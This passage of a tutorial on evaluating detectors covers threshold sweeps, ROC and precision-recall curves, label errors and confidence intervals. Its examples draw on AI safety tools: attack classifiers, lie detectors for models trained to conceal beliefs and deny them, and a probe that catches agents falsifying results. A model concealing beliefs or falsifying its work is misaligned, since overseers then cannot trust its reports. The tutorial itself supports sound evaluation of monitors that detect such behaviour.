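In their tests, the best setting with one verdict per alert removed 43% of the scanner's false alarms at a recall of 51.7%. With one verdict per detection, the model removed 48% at a recall of 55.2%, and a better prompt raised that recall to 62.1%. Grouping probably doesn't explain all of this gain, because the per-detection method also resends each web request and shows the model the new response.

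### Choosing the negatives

The false positive rate depends only on the negatives in a test set, so a checker can look excellent merely because its negatives are easy. Most discussions of test sets concentrate on the positives, which are rare and hard to collect. Negatives are plentiful, so it is tempting to use whichever ones are at hand.

In cybersecurity, a harmless request can be a hard negative because someone defending a network may ask almost the same question as someone attacking one. Both questions also resemble ordinary programming requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore used four separate false positive rates: for ordinary harmless prompts, for harmless prompts that resemble attacks, for harmless multi-turn conversations that resemble attacks, and for long samples of random traffic.

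An AUROC pooled over easy and hard negatives can be high even when a checker does much worse on the hard ones. For example, a hypothetical checker has an AUROC of 0.70 against hard negatives and 1 against easy negatives, which all score below every positive. Its AUROC on a mixture is the average of these two values, weighted by each type's share of the negatives. At any threshold above the easy negatives' scores, every false positive is a hard negative.

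| Hard negatives as a share of all negatives | AUROC | False positive rate on hard negatives when the overall rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.85 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.97 | 10% |
| 2% | 0.994 | 50% |

Adding easy negatives to the test set compresses the ROC curve toward the left edge of the graph, even though the checker hasn't changed. The recall reported at a 1% false positive rate then comes from a threshold with a much higher false positive rate on the harder negatives, which are the ones that matter.

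The overall rate of 1% in the last row is accurate for an operator if only 2% of its harmless traffic consists of hard negatives. It would badly mislead a security company, most of whose prompts are hard negatives, and it hides that the checker blocks half of the legitimate questions from defenders. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of negative lets the operator and the security company each combine the rates in the proportions they expect.

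Negatives should also match the positives as closely as possible in everything except what the detector is meant to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained models to conceal a belief, for instance that the user is female, and asked each model directly whether it knew the user's gender. As negatives they used questions of the same form about the user's age or hair colour, which the model could truthfully say it didn't know. If a detector reacts to any awkward question about hidden knowledge, it will flag these negatives too, and they will count as false positives.

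HALLMARK has an unwanted difference between its misdescribed and genuine references. Most of the misdescribed works are altered copies of real entries, while nearly all the genuine references came straight from a bibliography database. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on surface features, such as which fields were present, how long they were and how many authors there were. Without looking anything up or interpreting the text, it reached 47% recall at a false positive rate of 4.5% on the development set. A baseline of this kind takes little effort, and any recall it achieves may have nothing to do with checking references.

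### Checking the labels

The labels for a lie detector are unusually hard to get right because they depend on what the model believes, which nobody can look up. Under the definition that Cooney and colleagues use, a statement is a lie only if it is false and the speaker believes it is false.

One common workaround is to ask a model the same question in harmless and alarming ways. Liars' Bench, a collection of test sets for lie detectors, does this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. If the model picks the right answer when the question seems harmless and a wrong one when it seems dangerous, the benchmark labels the wrong answer a lie. This works only if the answer key is correct.

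Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had a language model without the usual refusals audit the answer key. It flagged about 30% of the original questions, mostly because the marked answer was wrong. Manual spot checks suggested a similar error rate. In the lie-detection samples, the auditor disagreed with 13% of the labels on honest answers and 34% of the labels on lies. The gap makes sense because a model is more likely to switch between options when the key is wrong or the question is ambiguous, and answers are labelled as lies when the model switches. The auditor also makes mistakes, and the researchers don't know how much the labelling errors affect published results. In another team's version of the same test, the audit found only one label that seemed plainly wrong, and Cooney and colleagues judged that label correct.

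The effect on a curve is easy to calculate if the errors are unrelated to the checker's scores. Let $r$ and $f$ be the true recall and false positive rate, $a$ the share of labelled positives that are really negatives, and $c$ the share of labelled negatives that are really positives. Then

$$\text{measured recall} = (1-a)\,r + a\,f, \qquad \text{measured false positive rate} = (1-c)\,f + c\,r$$

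If every disagreement in that audit were a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would appear to have 66% recall and a false positive rate of 13%. Even a much smaller label error rate makes the strict end of the curve unreliable. With $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, mislabelling 2% of the negatives raises the measured false positive rate from 1% to 2.8%. A false positive rate of 0.1% can't be measured if 1% of the negatives are really positives.

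Expert labels need checking as well. Hard2Verify is a set of 200 proofs written by language models, in which mathematicians labelled every step. Nie and colleagues re-examined it and changed the labels of five proofs from valid to invalid, and an independent expert confirmed the changes. One proof relied on a theorem that doesn't exist, another left out half of the argument, and a third used an upper bound as if it were an equality.

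A fourth proof was about cutting a rectangle into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. According to the proof, every cut must then run the whole way across. A counterexample is a square whose top half is one rectangle and whose bottom half is two smaller squares. The cut between the squares stops halfway up, at a point that is a corner of only two pieces.

The original labels marked only 42 proofs as valid, including the five wrong ones. A perfect verifier would have flagged all five and received a false positive rate of 12%. To meet a limit of 5%, it would have had to pass at least three of them, and raising the threshold that far could have let through many other wrong proofs.

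The easiest way to find label errors is to reread the cases where the checker and the label disagree, starting with the highest-scoring negatives. This is worth doing, but every correction it produces improves the checker's figures, and it misses cases where the checker and the label are both wrong. HALLMARK's development set had 27 real papers labelled "hallucinated", most of them because a language model told to invent references had reproduced real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 19 of the 27, and under the old labels those flags counted as correct. A review of its disagreements would have found the other eight errors but missed these 19. Having someone who can't see the scores read a random sample of the agreements guards against this.

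Labels can also favour a checker that draws on a similar source to the labels themselves. Cooney and colleagues wanted to be sure that their models held the beliefs they denied, so they kept only the answers where the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. A judge that reads this reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of negatives not flagged) of 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for detectors that don't read it. The researchers say this selection partly explains the judge's lead, because it removed the lies that would be hardest for such a judge to detect.

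### Cases that nobody labels

In a working system, people usually label only what the checker flags, so they can measure precision but never see the positives the checker missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias. For example, patients with a positive screening result go on to a biopsy and most patients with a negative one go home, so a study of the biopsied patients makes the test look far more sensitive than it is.

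Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. It calculates the test's sensitivity and specificity from the share of patients with each test result who have the disease. Verification doesn't distort that share as long as doctors choose whom to verify using only the result and other recorded facts. The equivalent for a checker is to label a random sample of the cases below the threshold and weight each one by the number of cases it represents.

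Suppose a checker flags 400 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers find that 100 of the flags are correct. They then draw 400 of the 9,600 unflagged transcripts at random and find four positives. Each transcript in that sample represents 24 unflagged transcripts.

| | Transcripts | Labelled | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,600 | 400 | 4 | 96 |

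Estimated recall is 100 out of 196, or 51%. Pooling the 800 labels without the weights would give 100 out of 104, or 96%. It would also give a false positive rate of 43% (300 of 696 labelled negatives), compared with a weighted estimate of about 3%.

Lawyers use the same kind of sample when software helps them search millions of documents for material they must hand to the other side. They read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. This rate can be misleadingly low. In the example above, it is only 1% even though the checker missed half of the positives.

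The reviewers also found only four positives, too few to estimate recall precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%, so recall could be anywhere from 29% to 79%. Even if the reviewers had found no positives in 400 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, which would mean 72 missed positives and a recall of 58%.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, makes better use of the reviewers' time. For example, 600 unflagged transcripts might score just below the threshold and 9,000 might score lower. The reviewers read 200 from each group and find 20 positives in the upper group and one in the lower. Each positive has a weight of 3 in the upper group and 45 in the lower, so the estimated misses are 60 and 45. Skipping the lower group would have halved the reading but made the recall estimate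 too high, at 62% instead of 49%. The same weighted labels can be used for a whole sweep, because the recall at any threshold is the weighted share of positives that score at or above it.

The sample has to be random within each group. Missed cases found through complaints or news stories are useful for improving the checker, but they cannot be used to estimate recall, even with weighting, because nobody knows how many other misses went unnoticed.

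When experts read only the cases the checker passes, as in the arrangement Nie and colleagues study, they don't see the cases it wrongly rejects. The random sample then has to come from the rejected cases.

### Getting a score from a language model

Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini models to spot attacks, and the models returned only a yes or no. There are three common ways to get a finer score from a language model.

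*Token probabilities.* A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. If the question is "Is this answer a lie?", the probability of "yes" relative to "no" can serve as the score. One of the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after it has answered, records how strongly the model's probabilities favour "yes" on each, and trains a small classifier on the 50 numbers. They couldn't train this detector for models whose step-by-step reasoning can't be switched off. Some commercial services don't reveal the probabilities.

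The model can state its confidence as a number. Cooney and colleagues had their judge rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was that a model was lying, and they counted ratings of 8 or more as lies, a threshold they chose by judgment. Such a scale has at most 11 values, and models rarely use all of them. In HALLMARK, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gave a median confidence of 0.95 whether they were right or wrong.

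*Votes.* The share of "reject" verdicts over repeated runs gives $n + 1$ possible values for $n$ runs, at $n$ times the cost.

A score with few values has few thresholds, because no threshold can flag only some of the cases that share a score. Kim and colleagues swept a threshold across the stated confidences of eight tools and compared the best F1 with the F1 at the default threshold of 0.5. The gain was under 0.35 percentage points for seven tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 8 points, but its false positive rate rose from 10% to 34%.

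F1 on a benchmark made up mostly of positives is a poor guide to the strict end of the curve. It is more informative to compare the AUROC computed from a checker's stated confidences with the area its yes-or-no verdicts give on their own. The verdicts give a single operating point, and joining it to the two corners of the ROC graph with straight lines gives an area of $(1 + r - f)/2$, where $r$ is the true positive rate and $f$ is the false positive rate. If the AUROC is hardly larger than this, the confidences add almost nothing to the verdicts. The last two columns show another check, in which Kim and colleagues set aside the tenth of cases where each model was least confident.

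| | AUROC from verdicts alone | AUROC with confidences | False positive rate, all answered cases | False positive rate, most confident 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 16.1% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Large | 0.73 | 0.74 | 25.0% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 70.2% | 69.9% |

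The two Claude models' confidences carry some usable information. DeepSeek-V3.2's carry practically none, and a smooth-looking curve drawn from them would be an illusion.

A vote count can also offer too few thresholds to meet a target. Nie and colleagues collected 16 verdicts on each of 100 valid competition proofs and looked for a threshold that would keep the false positive rate on new proofs below 5%. Some of the valid proofs had drawn 16 "reject" votes, so even a threshold of 16 votes missed the target, and the only rule that met it was to reject nothing. With a target of 10%, they could reject proofs with at least 15 "reject" votes, which caught 29% of the invalid proofs in the test.

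More votes reduce the randomness in each proof's score, but a valid proof that the model rejects every time will still have the highest possible score after 64 runs. When Nie and colleagues picked the best threshold on the test proofs, with a 5% limit, recall did not improve with more votes. It was 41.4% with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64. Averaging a 0-to-10 grade over several runs can also break ties, but it can't separate proofs that the model doesn't distinguish.

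### Counting abstentions

Many checkers can also return "uncertain". There are three ways to count these answers, and the choice can matter more than the threshold. On HALLMARK's development set, bibtex-updater left 154 of 1,119 references undecided.

| Treatment of the undecided references | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Counted as not flagged | 82.0% | 5.1% |
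| Counted as flagged | 98.7% | 14.0% |

Leaving out the 154 undecided references produces the best-looking figures, but these don't describe a system anyone could run, because an operator has to do something with those references. A checker could also reach perfect scores this way by answering only the easiest case. Undecided cases should count as flagged if the operator sends them to a reviewer, since they add to the reviewer's workload, and as unflagged if the operator lets them through. In a sweep, all of them should have one fixed place in the ranking. When Kim and colleagues count abstentions as flags, they assign them a score of 0.55, just above the default threshold.

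The number of abstentions also depends on the prompt. On a sample of 150 references, a prompt that encouraged GPT-5.1 to admit uncertainty raised its abstentions from none to 19%. Its false positive rate, excluding abstentions, fell from 58% to 25%. Because changing the prompt can change these rates, each new prompt requires a new sweep.

Technical failures need a category of their own. Calls to the service running DeepSeek-R1 failed on 22% of HALLMARK's test set, and these failures looked like abstentions. Recall was 81% with them left out and would have been 64% with them counted as unflagged. Failures may also cluster in particular kinds of cases. When Kim and colleagues tried biomedical references, a content filter blocked both Claude models' answers on the same five genuine papers, all about virology or immunology, and on nine or ten of the fabricated references. The saved results recorded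 all of these as generic errors, so someone working from the file alone could not have told a blocked answer from a dropped connection.

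## Running the sweep, drawing the curve and putting error bars on it

Once every case has a label and a score, the sweep takes only a few lines of code.

1. Count the positives and negatives, and sort all the cases from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Start with a threshold above the highest score. The checker flags nothing, so TP and FP are both 0.
3. Lower the threshold to the next distinct score. Add the positives with that score to TP and the negatives with that score to FP.
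4. Record the threshold, the two counts and the rates that follow from them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the lowest score, where the checker flags everything.

The ten cases from the opening section, with four positives and six negatives, give eleven rows.

| Threshold | Case added | TP | FP | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
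| 0.95 | P | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | P | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | N | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | P | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | N | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | N | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | P | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | N | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | N | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | N | 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

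The ROC curve can also be drawn by hand, with a method from Flach (2007), in *UAI’07 tutorial on ROC analysis*. Start at the bottom left and go down the sorted list, moving up by 1/4 for each positive and right by 1/6 for each negative. Each move to the right adds a column of width 1/6 to the area under the curve, and the column is as tall as the recall at that moment. The six columns give

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{2}{4}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{4}{4}+\frac{4}{4}+\frac{4}{4}\right) = \frac{20}{24} = 0.83$$

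The numerators count the positives that rank above each negative, which is why the area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

For average precision, only the four rows that add a positive matter. Recall rises by 1/4 in each of them, and the precision in that row is the height of the column:

$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{4}\left(1+1+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{4}{7}\right) = 0.83$$

It's a coincidence that the two areas agree to two decimals.

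Some evaluations instead sweep a fixed grid of thresholds, such as 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. That can miss most of the curve when scores bunch together. If a probe scores nearly all positives between 0.99 and 1, the whole useful range lies above the last grid point.

### Cases with the same score

Step 3 adds all cases with the same score at once because no threshold can separate them. Suppose the ten-case checker gave only three scores, with high for the first four cases, medium for the next three and low for the last three. The sweep would have three points after the starting point, and the ROC curve would join these points with straight lines. A diagonal line counts each tied positive-negative pair as half right, so the AUROC would be 20.5/24, or 0.85.

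Code that updates the counts after every case wrongly breaks ties by the order of the rows in the file, and so draws points that no threshold can reach. With the three-level scores, average precision is 0.95 if the positives come first within each tied group and 0.62 if the negatives do. A test file that lists all its positives at the top will therefore inflate the average precision of any checker with coarse scores, including one that counts votes.

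### Joining the points on a precision-recall curve

An operator can achieve the expected recall and false positive rate at any point on a straight line between two points on a ROC curve by choosing randomly between their thresholds for each case. Tossing a fair coin gives the point halfway between the two, and a weighted coin gives the other points on the line.

Precision doesn't mix evenly this way, as Davis and Goadrich (2006) pointed out in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, because the coin mixes counts and precision is a ratio of counts. Their example has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One threshold gives 5 true and 5 false positives and a lower one gives 10 and 30, so each extra true positive between them brings five extra false positives.

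| TP | FP | Recall | Actual precision | Precision on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The error from joining points with straight lines is largest when two points are far apart. Davis and Goadrich describe a classifier with a single known point, at 2% recall and perfect precision, on data where fewer than 1% of cases are positive. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.031 with the correct curve and 0.50 with straight lines.

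A language model that gives only verdicts is in nearly the same position. At a 2% base rate, the recall and false positive rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro on HALLMARK give one point on the precision-recall curve, with 16% precision. Joining the points with straight lines from a starting precision of 1 gives an AUPRC of 0.32, while average precision, which uses steps, is 0.09.

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, examined ten software packages, which they estimated had been used in more than 3,000 published studies, and found that the packages join the points in different ways. For one classifier, a yes-or-no rule for whether a blood cell was of a certain type, the ten packages gave six different AUPRCs, from 0.416 to 0.684. Joining the points with steps generally gave the lowest values, and joining them with straight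 lines gave the highest. For AUROC, most of the packages gave identical values.

The differences also changed rankings. When Chen and colleagues rescored a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first by some calculations and last by others. Some packages start every curve at a precision of 1, even when the highest-scoring case is a negative, and one orders tied cases as they appear in the file.

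Average precision is the easiest safe choice. *VUS* (2025), a paper on measuring anomaly detection, uses it because straight lines between points overestimate the area. A curve drawn with the correct interpolation is just as sound. For the three-level scores above, its area is 0.72, close to the average precision of 0.71, while straight lines give 0.82. Precision and recall can also be rescaled into "gains", for which straight lines are valid. *meval* (2025), an evaluation toolbox, includes a new implementation of this because the original had been unmaintained for years.

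Chen and colleagues ask authors to name the package, its version and the method. Naming the package alone isn't enough, because scikit-learn, a popular Python library, offers both methods. Its `average_precision_score` function connects the points with steps, while its general-purpose `auc` function, when given the output of `precision_recall_curve`, connects them with straight lines.

### Choosing the axes

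Linear axes suit a checker that will flag a large share of negatives, such as one that screens out easy cases before a full review. If false alarms must be rare, a logarithmic axis for the false positive rate shows the relevant part of the curve more clearly. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so it can't show points with no false alarms. The plot would therefore omit the ten-case checker's best result, a recall of 50% with no false alarms, but the caption can state it.

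A logarithmic false positive axis makes a curve look most detailed where it has the least data. The lowest nonzero false positive rate a test can measure is one divided by the number of negatives. HALLMARK's test set has 312 genuine references, so its curve starts at 0.32%. The range from there to 3.2% takes up about 40% of the axis, but only ten false positives determine the curve's shape in that range.

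If misses are also rare, the recall axis needs stretching too, since 99% and 99.9% are almost the same height on an ordinary axis. Speech researchers had this problem when they compared speaker recognition systems, whose ROC curves all crowded into the top left corner. In 1997, Martin, Doddington and colleagues proposed the detection error tradeoff (DET) curve in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*. It plots the miss rate (one minus recall) against the false positive rate, with both axes on a "normal deviate" scale. Lower curves are better.

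The scale replaces each rate with the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a bell curve lies. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1, 2.3% becomes about −2 and 0.13% becomes about −3. If the scores of positives and negatives both follow bell curves, the DET curve is a straight line, and if the bell curves are equally wide, it slopes down at 45 degrees. Of the two people in the opening section with equally good memories for faces, one misses 16% of the old faces and wrongly recognises 16% of the new, which is about (−1, −1) on this scale. The other misses 2% and wrongly recognises 50%, which is about (0, −2). Both points lie on the same 45-degree line.

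Extending a straight DET curve to false positive rates that the test was too small to measure assumes that the scores still follow a normal distribution in the far tail, where there is no data to check this. A few odd negatives with very high scores, such as papers with unusual titles, would bend the curve there.

### Marking thresholds on the curve

None of these plots shows the threshold itself, so the important points need a mark with the threshold score beside it. The first is the point for the threshold the checker uses now, even if it's only a default of 0.5. If a language model gives both verdicts and confidences, the verdicts alone give another point. Any limit the operator stated in advance, such as a 1% false positive rate, should also be marked.

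Martin and colleagues put two marks on each DET curve. A star shows the system's actual yes-or-no decisions, and a circle shows the point with the lowest weighted sum of errors. In their speaker recognition example, a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm. If the marks are far apart, the developers chose a poor threshold for those weights, even if the system's scores are good. The circle slightly understates the error because it is chosen as the best point on the same data used to measure the error. Removing this bias requires fresh cases.

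### The uncertainty at one threshold

Each rate in a sweep is a share of a limited number of cases. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result. If $x$ of $n$ cases are flagged, the ends of the 95% interval, $p_L$ and $p_U$, solve

$$\Pr(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of flags among $n$ independent cases. In a spreadsheet, `BETA.INV(0.025, x, n-x+1)` gives the lower end and `BETA.INV(0.975, x+1, n-x)` the upper. With no flags the lower end is 0, and with all $n$ flagged the upper end is 1.

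| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-case checker at 0.75: 2 of 4 positives caught | 50% | 6.8% to 93.2% |
| *AgentDecept* probe at a 1% false positive rate: 7 of 37 caught | 18.9% | 8.0% to 35.2% |
| Same probe at 2%: 21 of 37 caught | 56.8% | 39.5% to 72.9% |
| Same probe at 5%: 37 of 37 caught | 100% | 90.5% to 100% |
| OSVERIFY: 2 of 50 valid proofs rejected | 4.0% | 0.5% to 13.7% |

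So the probe that caught 19% of falsifying runs could really catch as few as one in twelve or as many as one in three, and its perfect recall at the 5% setting is compatible with missing nearly one in ten. The intervals also treat the probe's thresholds as fixed. Zhang and colleagues set them using a sample of honest turns, and a different sample would have moved them a little. Even a small shift could change recall substantially, because recall triples between the 1% and 2% settings.

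The last row comes from the trial in which Nie and colleagues set thresholds on separate valid proofs, here with a 5% target. The verifier rejected 2 of 50 proofs, which is within the target, but 50 proofs are too few to confirm that its true rate is 5% or lower. A verifier with a true rate of 10% would reject two or fewer of 50 about one time in nine.

An uncertain false positive rate makes precision even more uncertain when positives are rare. Suppose a citation checker has 90% recall and wrongly flags 2 of 50 genuine references. At a base rate of 2%, the ends of the interval for the false positive rate correspond to precisions of 79% and 12%. An editor couldn't tell from this test whether most flags would be right.

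The precision-recall curve is especially unreliable at its left end, where precision is calculated from very few flagged items. When only one item has been flagged, precision can only be 0 or 1. *Resolving power* relays the more general warning that the measured curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one when samples are small and positives are rare.

### How many negatives a claim needs

A test with no false alarms doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no false alarms among $n$ independent negatives is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

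$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for any series of more than 30 patients. A checker with no false alarms on 50 negatives could have a false positive rate of nearly 6%.

Statistical software often gives a higher limit, about 3.7/n. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* attributes this to the 2.5% chance of error that a 95% interval normally leaves at each end. With no events, the lower limit is zero and can't be wrong, so the interval really has 97.5% confidence. Either limit is fine if the author says which it is. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels.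 For example, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula above gives about 4.6/n for 99% confidence.

The rule also gives the number of negatives needed to support a claim. Claiming a false positive rate below 1% takes about 300 negatives with no false alarms. But a good checker can easily fail this test. One with a true rate of 0.5% would have a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 300 negatives. A larger test can allow a few false alarms and still support the claim.

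| False positive rate claimed | Negatives needed with no false alarms | With at most 2 | With at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 300 | 630 | 1,700 |
| below 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,300 | 17,000 |
| below 0.01% | 30,000 | 63,000 | 170,000 |
| Chance that a checker with half the claimed rate passes | 22% | 39% | 76% |

The evaluator has to fix the size of the test in advance. Adding negatives until the count falls within the limit gives a bad checker several chances to pass.

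*Estimating* a rate takes more cases than showing that it is below a limit. George Doddington, one of the inventors of the DET plot, suggested a "rule of 30": with at least 30 errors, one can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. Getting 30 false positives takes about 3,000 negatives if the true false positive rate is 1%, 30,000 if it is 0.1%, and 300,000 if it is 0.01%.

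Collecting that many negatives may be feasible, since most ordinary traffic is harmless, but someone has to confirm that they are negatives. If positives are very rare in the traffic, it is enough to read only the cases that the checker flags, because any positives among the unflagged cases will hardly affect the rate.

Positives are usually the scarcer class, and their number limits how precisely we can estimate recall. Near 50% recall, an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points requires about 100 positives, and plus or minus 5 requires about 400. The 37 falsifying runs give an interval of about plus or minus 17 points.

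### Cases that are related to each other

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent, but test cases often come in groups, such as several proofs of the same problem, many transcripts from one user, or all the turns of one run. A checker that misjudges one proof of a problem will probably misjudge the next one too, so the second proof adds less information than a proof of a different problem would.

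A standard approximation from survey statistics shows how much this can cost. If each group has $m$ cases and the correlation between errors within a group is $\rho$, then $n$ cases are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 10,000 harmless transcripts from 100 users, with a correlation of just 0.1. They are worth about 920 independent transcripts. With no false alarms, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% for 10,000 transcripts, but a more honest limit is around 0.3%.

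The bootstrap handles groups without a formula. The ordinary version randomly draws as many cases as the test set has, with replacement, recomputes the curve from them, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The interval for recall at a given threshold is the range containing the middle 95% of the recomputed values. For related cases, the clustered bootstrap draws whole groups instead. Hard2Verify has 200 proofs of 79 problems, so each round would draw 79 problems with replacement and include all of a problem's proofs each time it is drawn.

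The group to resample is the largest one whose members are likely to share errors, which may be the user rather than the conversation. With only a few groups, the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. Five users are too few to reliably estimate performance on a new user, however many transcripts each one supplied.

The bootstrap also fails when the count is zero. If a test has no false alarms, no redrawn set can have any either, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Likewise, 37 catches out of 37 give an interval from 100% to 100%. The exact interval is better in both situations, with each group counted as one case if the cases are related. For the 100 users, its upper limit would be 3%, meaning that up to 3% of users might get at least one false alarm over a similar number of transcripts.

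Error bars in papers don't always cover the uncertainty about new items. Nie and colleagues report that OSVERIFY caught 84.7% of the invalid proofs in Hard2Verify at a 5% limit, plus or minus 0.6 points. They calculated the 0.6 by redrawing the model's repeated judgments 2,000 times while keeping the proofs fixed, so it is useful for estimating how much the result would change if someone ran the verifier again on the same proofs. An operator who wants to know what to expect on new proofs needs the exact interval, which for 163 invalid proofs is roughly 78% to 90%. That is about ten times as wide, and grouping by problem would probably widen it further.

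### Comparing two checkers

If two checkers have overlapping intervals, the difference between them may still be real. When both have scored the same cases, most of the uncertainty comes from which cases were in the test, and this affects both checkers. A paired test removes this shared uncertainty by using only the cases where the checkers disagree.

Suppose checker A catches 80 of 100 positives and checker B catches 70. The totals don't settle whether A is better.

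| | Caught by A only | Caught by B only | Chance of a split at least this uneven if A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same catches | 15 | 5 | 4% |
| Very different catches | 30 | 20 | 20% |

The last column gives the result of the exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss. For 20 disagreements split 15 to 5, the result is the probability that 20 tosses would split at least that unevenly. The difference in recall is 10 points in both rows, but the first row is fair evidence for A and the second is weak evidence.

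Papers rarely report how often two methods disagree, but the totals sometimes limit the disagreements enough to test the difference. In the trial with separate threshold-setting proofs, at a 10% limit, voting caught 17 of 58 invalid proofs and OSVERIFY caught 47. OSVERIFY missed 11, so voting caught at most 11 that OSVERIFY didn't. In that worst case, OSVERIFY alone caught 41 proofs and voting alone caught 11, a split that would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. OSVERIFY's advantage in recall on these proofs is therefore well beyond chance, although it also rejected three of the 50 valid proofs and voting rejected one.

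McNemar's test compares two checkers, each at a fixed threshold. For a difference in AUROC, or in recall at a stated false positive rate, a paired bootstrap works better. Each round draws one set of cases, computes the figure for both checkers on that set, and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, that is evidence that one checker is better on that measure. Drawing separate cases for each checker would lose the pairing and make the interval too wide.

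### An interval at one threshold and a band around the curve

An exact interval for recall applies to a threshold chosen without looking at the test cases. "Recall at a 1% false positive rate" is slightly different if the threshold comes from the test negatives, because the threshold then varies with the sample. On HALLMARK's 312 genuine references, for example, a 1% limit allows three false positives, so the fourth-highest negative score determines how low the threshold can go. A bootstrap includes the uncertainty in the threshold only if it finds the threshold again in every round.

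Many plots shade a pointwise band, which is a 95% interval drawn at every point of the curve. Each interval contains the true value at its own point 95% of the time. The chance that the band contains the *whole* true curve is lower, because the curve could fall outside at any of many points. A reader who searches along a pointwise band for a spot where one checker clearly beats another will find one too often.

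A simultaneous band covers the whole curve at once, so it has to be wider than an interval for a single threshold. The simplest kind adds and subtracts $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ at every threshold, where $n$ is the number of positives for recall and the number of negatives for the false positive rate. This is 6 percentage points for HALLMARK's 519 positives and nearly 8 for its 312 negatives. The latter is too wide to be useful at the strict end of the curve, where a measured false positive rate of 1% could be anything up to 9%. The exact single-threshold interval for three false alarms in 312 is 0.2% to 2.8%.

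An operator seldom needs intervals that hold for the whole curve at once, so it's usually better to name two or three thresholds before the test and widen their intervals a little. With three thresholds, 98.3% intervals keep the chance that any of them misses the true value at or below 5%. A single point on a ROC curve also needs wider intervals, because it has one for the true positive rate and one for the false positive rate. Two 95% intervals form a box that contains the true point only about 90% of the time, so a 95% box needs intervals of about 97.5% for each rate.

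## Choosing the threshold for escalation

A sweep shows performance at each threshold, but not which threshold to use. The choice depends on how rare positives are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how many cases the reviewers can read. A default of 0.5 doesn't account for these factors, and scikit-learn's documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls it "most likely not optimal".

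Some thresholds come from the wording of a prompt. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds attack techniques in security reports. A language model scores how well the text supports each candidate technique, and the tool keeps those that score at least 0.7, because "strong support" begins there in the prompt's scoring rubric. Fixing the threshold in advance kept the developers from picking whichever value looked best on the test. But the rubric isn't based on how much harm a missed technique does to a security team.

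Suppose a checker scores 100,000 cases a day, of which 100 are positives, and its operator is choosing among three thresholds.

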